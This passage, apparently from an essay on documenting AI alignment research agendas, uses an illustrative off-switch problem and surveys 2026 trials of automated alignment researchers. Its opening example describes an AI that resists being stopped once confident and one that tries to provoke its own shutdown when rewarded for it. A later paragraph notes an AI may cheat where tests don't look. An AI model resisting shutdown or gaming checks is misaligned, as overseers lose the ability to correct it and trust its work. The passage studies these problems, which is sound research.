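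- Reason for stopping: As the AI learns, q falls. At q = 0.01 it defers only to people who are wrong less than about 2% of the time, so it resists once it is confident. Rewarding it for being stopped failed, because it then tried to get itself stopped.
- Test: Find a goal that makes the AI defer when q = 0.01 and e = 0.05, without giving it a reason to provoke or prevent being stopped. Or prove that no such goal exists.

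Researchers have studied more careful versions of this problem for about a decade as the off-switch game. The numbers here are only illustrative, but they show that the slogan is true only under conditions it doesn't state. Somebody who had only the slogan would have to rediscover the condition on e before reaching the point where Varga stopped.

With the full page, a reader can tell what Varga claimed and avoid repeating her failed attempt. Because the page contains an exact question, a search for the problem in different words is more likely to find it. An AI has something definite to try, and a person can check its answer against the test. If the assumptions turn out to be wrong, a later researcher can see which results depend on them, so the error is less likely to become entrenched.

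Somebody still has to choose the page over thousands of others and pay for the work. The test could also be the wrong one, since real people do not make mistakes with a fixed probability and an AI's goals may not be a number to maximise. The AI may cheat or make subtle errors in any part of the task that the test doesn't cover. If the problem is impossible to solve, the page can at most help somebody prove that.

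Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is a real example of such a document, for a much larger programme. It sets out the problems she wants to solve, what she and others have learned about them and which directions remain. She had described the agenda in 2018, but most of the later writing was technical. Kosoy says this left people confused about why the work mattered, and she repeatedly had to explain it in private. The discussion also records a conjecture that turned out to be false and possible ways to repair it, so later readers can avoid the same mistake.

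Writing everything down is harder than Varga's page suggests. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) describes her full-time job of learning Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to divide the world into the same concepts. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. An AI might learn faster, but it could not ask an author who had died or lost interest. So the best time to write an agenda down is probably soon after work on it stops, while the author still remembers why each alternative failed.

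### Trials in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an AI received an abandoned theoretical agenda and tried to continue it. In the closest test, part of a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs of automated researchers one human idea each, written as a short paper with its motivation, method, data and training plan. They told the AI to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the AI chose its own direction.

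This is evidence against the claim that current systems need human direction, at least on problems with a clear score. It is weaker evidence about the value of agendas, because the ideas were new proposals rather than work left over from years of research, and both sets of runs had the same survey of the literature. The survey may have mattered more than the ideas. In a separate test without internet access, a run with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for a run without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than these two did, so the benefit could be due to chance.

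Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which vague directions seemed to help. Nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy got a different starting point, brief and vague, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training data more weight. They recovered 97% of the performance the strong model would otherwise have lost by learning from the weaker one. Without different starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 70%. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt progress, though that is different from giving them a detailed idea.

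These results support Nesov's claim that people can influence what automated researchers study, but not his claim that better-understood ideas make better prompts, because neither experiment compared a slogan with a full account of the same idea. Both experiments also had a score that could be used to correct a poor starting point, and agent foundations has no such score.

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 discussion, Wentworth reports that his collaborator David Lorell tries to hand some of their agent foundations work to a language model about once a day. The models find relevant known facts, write useful code and occasionally complete a proof by combining a few known results. For anything novel, he found them "almost always useless", because they produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. When asked whether the newest models,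 Fable and Sol, were any different, one of the two researchers said they were still testing them.
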